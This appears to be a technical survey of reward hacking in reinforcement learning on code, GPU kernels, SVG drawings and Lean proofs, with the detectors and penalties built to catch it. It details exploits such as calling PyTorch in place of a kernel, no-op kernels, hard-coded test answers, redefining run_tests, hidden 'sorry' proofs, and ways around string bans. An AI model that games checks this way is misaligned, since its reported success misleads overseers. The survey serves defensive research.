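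The policy probably outputs digits because the cap counts tokens while the reward counts characters. Qwen models use one token per digit, so a response of 256 digits has 256 characters and receives a reward of −236. English prose averages roughly four characters per token, so a response that fills the cap with prose has about 1,000 characters and receives about −980. A model that tends to run on until the cap can gain hundreds of points by switching to digits, without learning to stop. Once every response consists of 256 digits, the policy no longer produces shorter responses, which would receive a much higher reward.

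The run also had a weak penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty pulled the policy back towards that model, as it does in an all-fail group, but the average reward stayed flat.

The post suggests several remedies, including a lower token cap, a larger model and a second model to penalise incoherent text, but doesn't test them. A lower cap wouldn't be enough by itself. With a cap of 20 tokens, twenty random digits would earn a perfect score, because the reward doesn't measure the quality of the summary.

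The same loss of signal can occur with drawings if the checker measures them after the token cap has cut them off. If the cap stops every drawing at the same number of tokens, a length reward based on tokens gives them all the same score, no matter how long each would have been without the cap.

### Limits on the reasoning before the program

The token cap during training usually covers the plan as well as the program, so a long plan can cause a legal file to be cut off. Suppose the cap is 8,000 tokens and a legal drawing takes 4,000. The drawing fits after 3,000 tokens of planning, but after 5,000, generation stops three quarters of the way through it. The checker then finds no closing tag and fails the file, although the finished drawing would have complied.

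Yu and colleagues found that penalising cut-off responses disrupted training on mathematics, because sound reasoning could lose reward just for being too long. When they left these responses out of the update, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 30% to 36%. Adding the ramp later raised it from 38% to 41%. They introduced their changes one after another, so the gains might differ in another order. The test also has only 30 problems, so three percentage points correspond to about one problem.

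Leaving out cut-off responses is riskier when the limit concerns the file itself. If the unfinished drawing already exceeds 10,000 bytes, it has broken the rule and should count as a failure. If it is still below 10,000 bytes, the finished file might have complied, so the case for excluding it is stronger. But exclusion can also make endless responses more likely, because training lowers the probability of finished failures without penalizing endless responses, and some of the lost probability can shift to them. Developers should therefore log how many responses reach the cap.

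*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) avoided most cut-offs with a cap of about 16,000 tokens, which fewer than 10% of responses exceeded at the start of training. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead began with a cap of 2,048 tokens and gradually raised it to 24,576 to prevent sudden growth in response length. For a code model, a low initial cap works only if a complete program fits under it.

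Zeng and colleagues also measured reasoning and answers separately. In their training on open-ended questions, a second model scored the answers and tended to prefer long ones. The policy responded by writing longer answers instead of reasoning more. They added a ramp based on the difference

answer length − reasoning length

The penalty is zero if the answer is at most 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, and it reaches −1 when the answer is 2,048 tokens longer. A policy could avoid this penalty on a long answer by padding its reasoning, so a separate penalty applies to answers of more than 1,024 tokens. This second penalty is 0.00025 for every token in the answer, up to 4,096 tokens, and a fixed 1 beyond that. There is a tiny flaw at the boundary, since an answer of 4,096 tokens loses 1.024 and one of 4,097 loses only 1.

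For a program with a hard size limit, the developer would want to constrain the file and the plan differently. A gate can enforce the limit on the file, while a mild penalty on the plan's length saves computing time. A single penalty on the length of the whole response, like the one in LEASH, lets the policy offset a longer file with a shorter plan, or the reverse.

Nohara and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty on reasoning can improve accuracy as well as reduce cost. They trained models with several penalties at different strengths. One of these, called ALP, gives a response this reward:

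R = correct − β × L × max(pass rate, 1/G)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, β sets the strength, L is the response length and G is the group size. The penalty is strongest on easy problems, so the policy keeps more room to reason about hard ones. On the 2024 AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.7% with the penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per response, and 19.5% without it, using more than 12,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write code showed the same pattern on two sets of Python problems, where its accuracy rose with length at first, peaked and then fell.

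When Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem, the most common answer was right more often as reasoning grew longer. For code, they counted programs as the same answer if they gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. But with long reasoning, more of the individual responses differed from the most common answer, and this eventually outweighed the improvement, so accuracy fell. The best length varied with the model and the method, so a developer has to find it by trying several penalty strengths.

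A penalty on reasoning length may also change how a model solves problems. The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that the penalty made lazy and shortcut strategies more common in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems, but concludes that it had no critically bad side effects overall. For code, an obvious shortcut would be a program that passes the visible tests without solving the problem, so it makes sense to check for such programs whenever the penalty is increased.

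## Permitted syntax and required constructs in GPU kernels

Models that write GPU kernels have a stronger incentive to use banned code than models that draw SVG pictures, because the banned code is the easiest correct answer to every kernel task. An SVG model gains little from a banned style element, since it can colour the same shape in a permitted way.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, carries out thousands of small calculations at once. A *kernel* is a program that runs on it, with many threads executing the same instructions on different pieces of data. The kernel below is in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for its GPUs. It performs ReLU, a common operation in neural networks that replaces every negative number with zero:

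```
__global__ void relu(const float* x, float* y, int n) {
  int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
  if (i < n) y[i] = x[i] > 0 ? x[i] : 0;
}
```

Each thread computes its own position i and processes one number. Triton, a more recent language, resembles Python and operates on blocks of numbers.

Most people who build neural networks never write a kernel, because they use PyTorch, a Python library whose operations launch kernels that specialists have already tuned. A custom kernel can still be faster, mainly because it can combine steps. When a network applies a convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring values) and then ReLU, PyTorch normally runs two kernels, and the first writes its result to memory for the second to read. A *fused* kernel applies ReLU to each number before writing it.

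Tasks usually come from KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks. The policy writes a replacement for each program. A checker runs both versions on random inputs and, if their outputs match, times both versions. The *speedup* is PyTorch's time divided by the replacement's time.

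The replacement kernel has to do the computation in CUDA or Triton, without calling the PyTorch operation it replaces. Comparing outputs can't reveal a violation, because a program that calls PyTorch always gives the right answer, with a speedup of about 1.

### Kevin and its score

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write CUDA, starting from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They used 180 KernelBench tasks for training and tested on 100 others, 80 of which they had created themselves. Each kernel gets the score

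S = 0.3 × correct + speedup × correct

where "correct" is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. A correct kernel at half of PyTorch's speed earns 0.8, one at the same speed earns 1.3, and any incorrect kernel earns 0. With a weight of 1 on correctness instead of 0.3, the policy settled for correct kernels and explored speed less, and its reward levelled off and then fell. With a weight of 0, the reward levelled off too.

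Training on single attempts stalled after about 50 steps, partly because many kernels needed only a small fix but scored 0. Baronio and colleagues then let the policy revise its work, with its earlier kernels and their error messages or speedups in the prompt. Each task got 16 runs of four attempts. An attempt's reward includes a share of the scores that come after it:

R_t = S_t + 0.4 × S_(t+1) + 0.16 × S_(t+2) + ...

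A third attempt that doesn't compile therefore earns 0.4 × 1.3, or 0.52, if the fourth is correct and as fast as PyTorch.

Revising a kernel can make it faster. On one test task, a three-dimensional convolution followed by three light operations, Kevin's first kernel ran 1.06 times as fast as PyTorch, the second didn't compile, and the third ran at only 0.61 times PyTorch's speed. The seventh reached 1.93 times because Kevin had set the size of the convolution window in advance, which let the compiler unroll the loops over it.

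These are the results on the 100 test tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup | Tasks with a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B, no further training | 56% | 0.53 | 23% |
| Trained on single attempts | 82% | 0.85 | 43% |
| Kevin, trained on revisions | 82% | 1.10 | 43% |

The figures count only each model's best kernel per task from 16 runs of eight attempts, so they overstate what a single run achieves. The average run solved 11% of tasks before training and 46% after. The model trained on revisions solved no more tasks than the one trained on single attempts, but its best kernels were faster.

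Two changes to the reward failed. When Baronio and colleagues gave credit for kernels that compiled or ran, the policy produced kernels that did only that, much like the programs that printed "0". They also penalized response length when training a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Within ten steps, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its reward collapsed. The penalty may have dominated training because writing less is much easier to learn than writing a correct kernel.

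### Three exploits and the strings banned to stop them

Under Kevin's reward, code that calls PyTorch instead of using its own kernel earns 1.3, more than any genuine kernel that is slower than PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues found models doing this in three ways.

The simplest exploit was to copy the reference implementation, for instance by calling `torch.nn.ReLU()`. The checker now gives 0 to any kernel that contains `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`.

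Other programs put a CUDA kernel inside a `try` block and called PyTorch in the `except` block, which runs if the kernel fails with an error. A program whose kernel crashed therefore still earned a reward of about 1.3. The checker now gives 0 to any program that contains `try` or `except`.

The third exploit uses inheritance, a feature that lets one Python class take over the contents of another:

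```
class ModelNew(Module):
    ...  # a CUDA version, which may not work

class ModelNew(Model):
    pass
```

Here `Model` is the PyTorch reference. Python keeps only the second definition, which has no code of its own and so behaves exactly like the reference. The checker now gives 0 to any program that contains `pass`, the Python keyword for an empty body.

If the checker searches the raw text, each ban also rejects legitimate programs:

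| Banned text | Legitimate code that contains it |
| --- | --- |
| `torch.nn` | `torch.nn.Parameter`, which stores the weights of a layer |
| `try` | A variable called `entry` or `geometry` |
| `except` | The comment "all rows except the last" |
| `pass` | The comment "second pass: divide by the sum" |

Most of these false rejections do little harm, because a policy can learn to leave a word out of its comments. The ban on `torch.nn` is more serious. Kevin's prompt explicitly permits `torch.nn.Parameter`, and its example program imports `torch.nn`. The kernels that Baronio and colleagues highlight, including the one with a speedup of 1.93, also use `torch.nn` and would score 0 under a literal search. The real check must therefore be narrower than its description, perhaps with exceptions for the permitted parts.

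Bans on the strings `torch.nn`, `pass` and `try` are also easy to get around. `torch.relu(x)` performs the same operation as its `torch.nn` equivalent, and so does `torch::relu(x)` in the C++ code that accompanies a CUDA kernel. A subclass needs no `pass` if its body contains a meaningless line such as `a = 1`. An `if` statement can replace `try` when the program can detect in advance that its kernel won't work.

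Baronio and colleagues had to extend the first ban because, on Level 2 tasks, the 32-billion-parameter policy fused the light operations and left the convolution, which takes most of the time, in PyTorch. They then gave a reward of 0 to any response that contained a PyTorch functional operator.

Training on revisions may weaken all these bans. If breaking a rule sets only that attempt's own score to zero, the attempt still receives 0.4 times the score of the next one. A policy could then start with a forbidden program and replace it later with little loss of reward.

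One loophole came from the order in which KernelBench's original checker ran the programs, not from the text of the kernel. The checker ran the reference first and the new kernel immediately afterwards, so the new kernel could receive the same memory for its output. That memory still held the reference's correct answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the output passed. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first.

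### A model that could only cheat

Before using QwQ-32B, Baronio and colleagues trained a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which cheated often and failed to learn the task. They suggest that it produced almost no correct kernels, so only the programs that called PyTorch earned a positive reward. In a group of 16 with one such program and 15 failures, GRPO gives the cheating program an advantage of +3.87.

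A perfect ban would give the same group 16 rewards of zero, and therefore no learning signal. It would stop the model from learning the exploit but wouldn't help it learn CUDA, so Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model.

### A required keyword

A rule can also require a construct. *AutoTriton* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Seed-Coder model to write Triton. After a warm start on about 14,000 examples, the model was trained using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if a program passed both the tests and a rule-based check that it was Triton code, and 0 otherwise.

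Every Triton kernel needs the marker `@triton.jit` above its definition, so a program without the marker contains no kernel. Li and colleagues counted such programs on two sets of tasks:

| Training | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench Level 1 (100 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66 | 10 |
| Warm start only | 4 | 4 |
| Warm start, then a reward for passing tests | 18 | 25 |
| Warm start, then a reward for tests and the Triton check | 5 | 6 |

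The warm start taught the model to write Triton, but rewarding it only for passing tests undid part of that training. Adding a Triton check to the reward kept the number of outputs without a Triton kernel close to its level after the warm start.

However, the marker says nothing about what the kernel does. This program has it:

```
@triton.jit
def relu_kernel(x_ptr, y_ptr, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
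    ...  # a complete, working ReLU kernel

class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(x)
```

Li and colleagues found programs that contain a complete kernel but never run it, because `forward`, the function that the checker calls, calls PyTorch directly. Others used Triton for the ReLU after a convolution and left the convolution itself to PyTorch. Li and colleagues describe such low-quality programs as very common in every model they evaluated.

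When Li and colleagues skipped the warm start, most of the programs that earned reward defined a kernel and never called it. The reward still rose steadily, so the reward curve did not reveal the problem.

### Six exploits and what each check can catch

In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton and collected six exploits. They added a *reachability* check on the syntax tree. It starts from the main class and collects the name of every function and class mentioned there, then does the same in each one's definition until it finds no new names. The program passes if at least one of these names belongs to a kernel in the file.

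Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, check which kernels run instead of inspecting the source code. Their system, KernelGym, hooks into the part of Triton that launches kernels and records each one that runs. KernelGym marks a program as incorrect if it launches no Triton kernel.

The table applies a keyword search and these two checks to the six exploits. The entries follow from how the checks work, since neither paper reports which exploits each check caught:

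| Exploit | What the program does | Contains a kernel | Kernel is reachable | Kernel runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation | No | No | No |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | Yes | No | No |
| Ghost optimization | Calls the kernel only in a branch that never executes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unused output | Runs the kernel and discards its result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
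| Identity kernel | Computes the answer in PyTorch, then copies it with a kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add 0 or multiply by 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A syntactic check proves only that a construct is present, or at most that the program could reach it. Showing that the kernel ran requires evidence from execution. Even that isn't enough for the cases in the last three rows, where the kernel runs but PyTorch still does the computation.

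### Training with a record of launched kernels

Liu and colleagues tested whether their launch record matters for training. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base a warm start, then trained it on revisions, once with the launch-record check and once without. They evaluated both runs with the check on, so neither could gain from cheating. Without the check, progress stopped after about 50 steps, while the run with the check kept improving.

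For a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the check, the share of cheating programs on Level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3%. On Level 1 the share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, whose training required only the Triton check.

The launch record also guards against programs that skip the real computation in training mode, which is the default for PyTorch models. One such program looked very fast, so KernelGym times each program in both training and evaluation modes.

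### Language models as judges

Tehrani and colleagues use GPT-5 as a judge to catch kernels that run without doing the work. The judge receives each program that passes the reachability check, along with a description of the known exploits, and can also report exploits of other kinds. The policy is also a version of GPT-5, so the judge may miss the same things the policy does.

Tehrani and colleagues reward a correct kernel with σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They measure speedup against PyTorch's own compiler, a harder baseline than ordinary PyTorch. A kernel as fast as the compiler's earns 0.55, one twice as fast earns 0.77, and an extremely slow one still earns 0.31. The reward therefore favours correctness more than speed, and correctness also improved more than speed. On 264 problems with one attempt each, the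 share of correct kernels rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, while the average speedup of the correct ones rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. They didn't train without the checks, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on them.

Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measure the effects of such checks most clearly in *TritonRL*. They trained Qwen3-8B using a program that looks for kernel calls and forbidden PyTorch modules, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as a judge. The judge's instructions require all core computation to be in Triton and forbid kernels that only copy data or that omit a necessary step, such as computing the mean in a normalization.

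Woo and colleagues scored the same outputs with and without these checks. A task counts as solved if at least one of ten programs is correct:

| Model | Level 1, without checks | Level 1, with checks | Level 2, without checks | Level 2, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 69% | 79% | 14% |
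| TritonRL, warm start only | 60% | 54% | 67% | 13% |
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

AutoTriton appears to solve nearly all Level 2 tasks when the checks are left out, but almost none when they are applied. Level 2 tasks are sequences of operations, so a model can easily write one small kernel and leave the rest to PyTorch. TritonRL, which was trained with the checks, loses much less on Level 1, but the checks still reject more than two thirds of its apparent successes on Level 2.

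Some of the rejected programs followed the instructions. The evaluation prompt lets the model replace some operations with Triton kernels and "leave others unchanged", but the judge rejects programs that leave core computation to PyTorch. A model that wrote a fast kernel for one operation and kept PyTorch's convolution did what the prompt allowed. The drop for a general model such as DeepSeek-R1 therefore partly reflects the mismatch between the two rules. A developer who wants the stricter rule should also state it in the prompt.

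The judge could also reject legitimate kernels. One of its rules requires the operation to be complex enough to benefit meaningfully from a custom kernel, and Level 1 includes tasks that may not qualify, such as a plain ReLU. Such rejections can't have happened very often, because TritonRL had at least one valid program in ten for every Level 1 task. Woo and colleagues don't report how often the judge is wrong.

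A comparison between models with the same starting point suggests that the choice of check also changes what a policy learns. AutoTriton started from Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, and Woo and colleagues trained that model with their own method as well. These are the Level 2 results with the checks on:

| Model | Tasks with a valid program | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed-Coder, no further training | 49% | 1% |
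| AutoTriton | 11% | 1% |
| Seed-Coder with TritonRL's training | 86% | 17% |

AutoTriton's training made valid programs rarer. The two methods also used different warm-start examples and training tasks, so the checks may explain only part of the difference.

A model's measured success rate depends heavily on what the checker requires. Using the launch record, Liu and colleagues found that 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs for Level 2 were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. Under TritonRL's checks, only 1% of the tasks had at least one correct program in ten. The evaluations differ in other ways, but a major reason for the gap is probably that one small kernel satisfies the launch record, while TritonRL's judge requires the main computation to be in Triton.

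### Learning under strict checks

Strict checks make successes rarer, so reinforcement learning needs to start from a policy that is already capable. Tehrani and colleagues first tried Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, but the reward soon levelled off, and they chose GPT-5 instead. Woo and colleagues succeeded with an 8-billion-parameter model after first training it on about 60,000 examples written by a larger model.

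The choice of training tasks also mattered. Woo and colleagues trained one policy only on single operations and another only on sequences of operations. On Level 2, which consists of sequences, the policy trained on single operations solved 23% of tasks, while the policy trained on sequences solved 16%. They suspect that full successes on sequences were too rare to learn from.

TritonRL also splits its reward by token. Plan tokens are rewarded with the speedup, capped at 2, and code tokens with 1 if the program is correct. The code tokens are therefore not penalized when a correct kernel is slow because it follows a poor plan. Both rewards are zero if the program fails a check. On Level 1, the policy trained this way solved 78% of tasks, compared with 65% to 75% for policies trained with the same mixture of the two rewards on every token.

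### Measuring how much work a kernel does

A program can meet a requirement to use Triton and still miss its purpose, which Liu and colleagues call *lazy optimization*. In one of their examples, the policy wrote a Triton kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. The program used the kernel's result, but the kernel took only 0.014% of the total GPU time, compared with 86.15% for the Triton kernels in a better program.

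They measured this with a *profiler*, a tool that records how long each kernel takes, and added the share to the reward:

R = correct × (1 + speedup + share)

The speedup is capped at 3. A lazy program with a speedup of 1.02 gets a reward of about 2.02, and a fused one with a speedup of 1.3 and a share of 0.86 gets 3.16. Without the share, their rewards would differ by only 0.28. Liu and colleagues also remove most lazy programs from training by dropping every program with a share below 0.3. They keep every program with a share above 0.4, and keep those in between with a probability that rises with the share.

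Without these measures, the percentage of Level 2 programs with a speedup of at least 1.2 stopped rising after about 100 steps, and making training more stable didn't help. With them, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 20.0%, up from 5.6% after the warm start, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached 25.6%. The gains were much smaller against PyTorch's compiler, which already fuses many operations. Only 1.9% of the larger model's programs were at least 1.2 times as fast as the compiled version.

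A reward for taking up time might seem to encourage slow kernels. Let B be the time of the PyTorch reference, k the time that a program spends in its own kernels, and o the time it spends in PyTorch operations. Leaving aside the cap and other overhead, the two terms add up to

B / (o + k) + k / (o + k) = (B + k) / (o + k)

If the program has replaced any real work, o is smaller than B, and the sum falls as k grows. Slowing a kernel down therefore lowers the reward.

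The identity kernel is an exception. It leaves all the work in PyTorch, so o equals B and the sum is 1 however long the copying takes. If the copying takes as long as the real computation, the share is 0.5, and the program passes the filter meant to catch lazy programs, because the profiler measures how long a kernel runs, not whether it contributes anything. The program still earns less reward than a good fused kernel, and Liu and colleagues don't report a policy that wrote such programs.

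A checker could enforce the ban more directly while the program runs. PyTorch allows other code to intercept its operations, so the checker could raise an error whenever the replacement calls a convolution or a matrix multiplication. All six exploits depend on PyTorch to produce the answer, so each would fail if the checker blocked the right operations. The word "pass" in a comment would do no harm. The checker would still need an allowlist for harmless operations, such as creating or reshaping an array. None of these five projects reports using such a check.

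## Forbidden content, from banned elements to learned detectors

A program can enforce a content ban by searching for a name if the forbidden content always has the same one, as SVG's `text` element does. Readable words in a picture and code that cheats on its tests have no fixed form, so a developer may need a trained detector to find them. A policy can learn to evade either kind of check.

### A caption written into the picture

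When Rodriguez and colleagues trained a model to draw SVG files from captions, they tried rewarding it with the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The policy learned to raise this score by writing the caption into the picture. For "a full moon at night", such a file might look like this:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <text x="5" y="50" font-size="8">a full moon at night</text>
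</svg>
```

The file contains no moon, but CLIP responds to writing in a picture as well as to objects, so the match is close.

Rodriguez and colleagues removed text elements, and related elements that could display the caption, before rendering each file. They also added a second model, based on Qwen2.5-72B, to judge the drawings. They do not report how often the policy wrote captions before or after these fixes.

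Removing text elements before scoring keeps captions from earning any reward but, like other cleaning, doesn't discourage the model from writing them. Chen and colleagues' gate discourages them by rejecting any file that contains a text element.

The second judge helps only if it loses more from the trick than CLIP gains. If writing the caption raises the CLIP score by a and lowers the judge's score by b, a weighted sum still rewards the trick whenever

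w_CLIP × a > w_judge × b

A judge that can read may also accept the written words as evidence that the picture fits.

### Letters drawn as shapes

Banning the text element doesn't ban writing. This file spells "MOON":

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <g fill="none" stroke="black">
    <path d="M5 60 V40 L12 50 L19 40 V60"/>
    <circle cx="33" cy="50" r="9"/>
    <circle cx="55" cy="50" r="9"/>
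    <path d="M68 60 V40 L82 60 V40"/>
  </g>
</svg>
```

It contains only a group, two paths and two circles, all elements that any useful allowlist has to permit. Neither removing text elements nor Chen and colleagues' gate would catch it.

A policy is less likely to discover this trick than the first one. To use a text element, it only has to copy the caption from the prompt, which takes a few tokens. Drawn letters probably earn no reward until several are legible, so training has no partial success to reinforce. Rodriguez and colleagues describe only the version with text elements.

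The top two entrants in the "Drawing with LLMs" competition exploited a similar weakness by hiding text in their drawings. clarkkev, who reported this, adds that the third- and fifth-place entrants found ways to optimise directly for the aesthetics part of the score. People devised these exploits, but a policy trained on the same score would have the same incentive.

To ban writing in any form, a checker has to examine the rendered picture, such as with a text-recognition program. The program may mistake a row of windows for letters, or miss faint writing that still influences the scorer. Before training, a developer can test whether the scorer rewards writing by taking a few drawings, adding the caption to each in several ways and scoring them again. If the scores rise, banning the text element will not solve the problem.

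### Missing proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, which its software can check step by step. Someone who hasn't finished a proof can put the word `sorry` in place of the missing part:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this file with only a warning, so a reward for accepted proofs has to ban the placeholder. Searching for the word isn't enough, because other Lean commands leave a gap in the proof in the same way.

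*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, to write Lean proofs. It used GRPO with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 for any other. Its tests included PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition.

The small model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one hadn't, using a mode that writes the proof without reasoning first. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 problems in this mode and 11 when it reasoned, although reasoning improved its results on another set of university problems. Ren and colleagues noticed that the proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into an ordinary number, and presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

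Lean users suspected a flaw in the checker. According to InfoQ (2025), Elliot Glazer of the research organisation Epoch AI warned that the PutnamBench proofs might be nonsense and contain a hidden `sorry`. He suspected the command `apply?`, which searches Lean's library for a theorem that fits the current step. On Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, Jason Rute explained that `Cardinal.toNat` could trigger the bug that let such a proof pass. In another discussion there, Auguste Poiroux compared the error to recently fixed bugs in a tool for running Lean from other software, but doubted that DeepSeek had used the affected mode.

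In one proof that Ren and colleagues print, the model proved very little. The problem concerns an n × n table whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The task is to show that if some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then a × b is at most n. The proof converts both sides with `Cardinal.toNat` and leaves the inequality itself to `apply?`. It never mentions that the rows are orthogonal. Without that condition the claim is false, since a 2 × 2 table full of 1s has a × b = 4 and n = 2.

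The paper therefore printed an apparent exploit as an example of success. It is less certain that the model learned the exploit through reinforcement learning. If the training checker had the same flaw, each such proof earned the full reward. The model could also have learned the pattern in an earlier stage, from supervised training on proofs that passed the checker.

A better check examines the axioms a finished theorem depends on. Lean tracks these, and `sorry` appears among them even when another command has inserted it. *ProofGate* (2026) combines this test with a list of banned commands and two other checks. It audited 635 published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover and found no `sorry` in any of them. Those proofs were for miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, so the audit doesn't rule out `sorry` in the small model's PutnamBench proofs.

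Lean itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug that affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and made a false proof of the theorem appear checked. No model in training was involved, but a policy rewarded by an affected version could have used the same bug to earn reward.

A valid proof can still fail to solve the intended problem if the problem statement is wrong. In a third Lean Zulip discussion, a user describes a miniF2F problem that had been mistranslated into Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved it with `exfalso`, a command for deriving any conclusion from a contradiction. Thomas Zhu suggested that the model may have learned to recognise and exploit such errors during reinforcement learning. No banned-word list or axiom check can catch this, because the proof is valid.

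### Programs that cheat on their tests

A ban on cheating is harder to write down. This function is supposed to return the largest number in a list, and one of the visible tests uses the list [3, 9, 2]:

```
def largest(xs):
    if xs == [3, 9, 2]:
        return 9
    return 0
```

Every construct in it is legitimate. Genuine solutions also handle some inputs separately, for example by returning 1 for the factorial of 0. Whether a special case is cheating depends on the problem and on the rest of the program.

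Some cheating can be prevented without judgement, by removing access that the policy never needed. If a program can edit the test file, the checker can restore the original before running the tests. Rodriguez and colleagues gave their policy control it didn't need when they let each SVG file's `viewBox`, which sets the dimensions of the drawing, determine the rendering size. The policy learned to declare a drawing of one unit by one, which made the renderer shrink both the drawing and the target picture until they had hardly any detail and looked alike. Rendering at the target's own size prevented this.

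A policy can hard-code answers even when it can't change the test. To discourage this, a developer can run a detector on each rollout and either lower the reward of flagged rollouts or leave them out of the update.

### Penalising or discarding flagged programs

A benchmark of interventions compared these two methods on Qwen3-4B, trained on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The checker tested each answer by calling a function named in the prompt, `run_tests`. A flaw let an answer define its own version of the function, which could then approve anything. Before training, the model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in only 0.09% of answers. With GRPO and no intervention, the model discovered the exploit after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, 79% of its answers passed only by cheating, and another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway.

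The difference between penalties and discarding follows from how GRPO computes advantages. Take a group of eight with one honest program that passes, three honest failures and four cheating programs that pass. A detector catches three of the four cheats. These are the resulting advantages if the trainer computes the mean and standard deviation over the rollouts that remain:

| Method | Honest pass | Honest failure | Caught cheat | Missed cheat | Total for cheating |
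| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 | +0.77 | +3.10 |
| Discard flagged programs | +1.22 | −0.82 | none | +1.22 | +1.22 |
| Reward of 0 if flagged | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | 0 |
| Reward of −1 if flagged | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 | +1.44 | −1.92 |

Discarding the cheats that a detector catches only removes their reward, so a single missed cheat still reinforces cheating. Penalising the caught cheats helps offset the reward from the missed one.

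In the benchmark, a perfect detector worked well with either method. Cheating was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with discarding, where it was still rising slowly. Discarding removed programs that passed only by cheating, but kept correct programs that also replaced the function, so replacing the function kept becoming more common. With both methods, the model became better at programming than one trained without the loophole.

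Detectors with errors produced less predictable results. In most runs, the model either stopped cheating completely or ended with a cheating rate of 40% to 60%. When the experimenters made the perfect detector wrong 10% of the time and used it for penalties, cheating averaged 15% over three runs, but the model had learned to cheat in only one of them. Across all the imperfect detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that used discarding and one that used penalties. A developer who sees no cheating in a single run may therefore have been lucky.

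A *probe* did better than the detector that was right 90% of the time, despite being less accurate. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal computations during writing to estimate whether the output is a cheat. With penalties, it was right on only 80% of rollouts, yet none of its three runs learned to cheat. Those runs contained at most three successful cheats each, so almost all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms about honest programs, which overall accuracy counts the same as missed cheats. The other detector's errors were random, so about one cheat in ten kept its full reward.

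False alarms also teach the policy to avoid harmless features of honest programs. In the benchmark, penalties reduced programming ability slightly more than discarding flagged rollouts did with an equally accurate detector. But discarding also fails if the detector flags too much. In one run it removed more than half of the rollouts, which gave the undetected cheats more influence among those that remained.

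### A detector trained on attempts

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a detector that also uses a model's internal computations. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems and used GPT-5.4 to check most of them for cheating. One version of the detector scores every token using two of the model's layers, then averages the eight highest scores. This version doesn't require running the model again, and it added only about 0.1 seconds to training steps that took 107 seconds.

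The detector learns to recognise attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. A detector trained only on successful cheating would learn to classify a program as honest if it deleted one failing test but overlooked another. Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector using AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen cheating attempt higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained on attempts reached between 0.96 and 1.00, while those trained on successes reached between 0.13 and 0.65. Failed attempts matter in reinforcement learning because a model may later succeed at cheating if nothing discourages it from trying.

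Their training reward was

R = pass − λ × s

where "pass" is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, s is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the penalty weight. These are averages over 16 runs with Qwen3-8B at each weight:

| Penalty weight λ | Cheating, as a share of passing programs | Honest passes, as a share of all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
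| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

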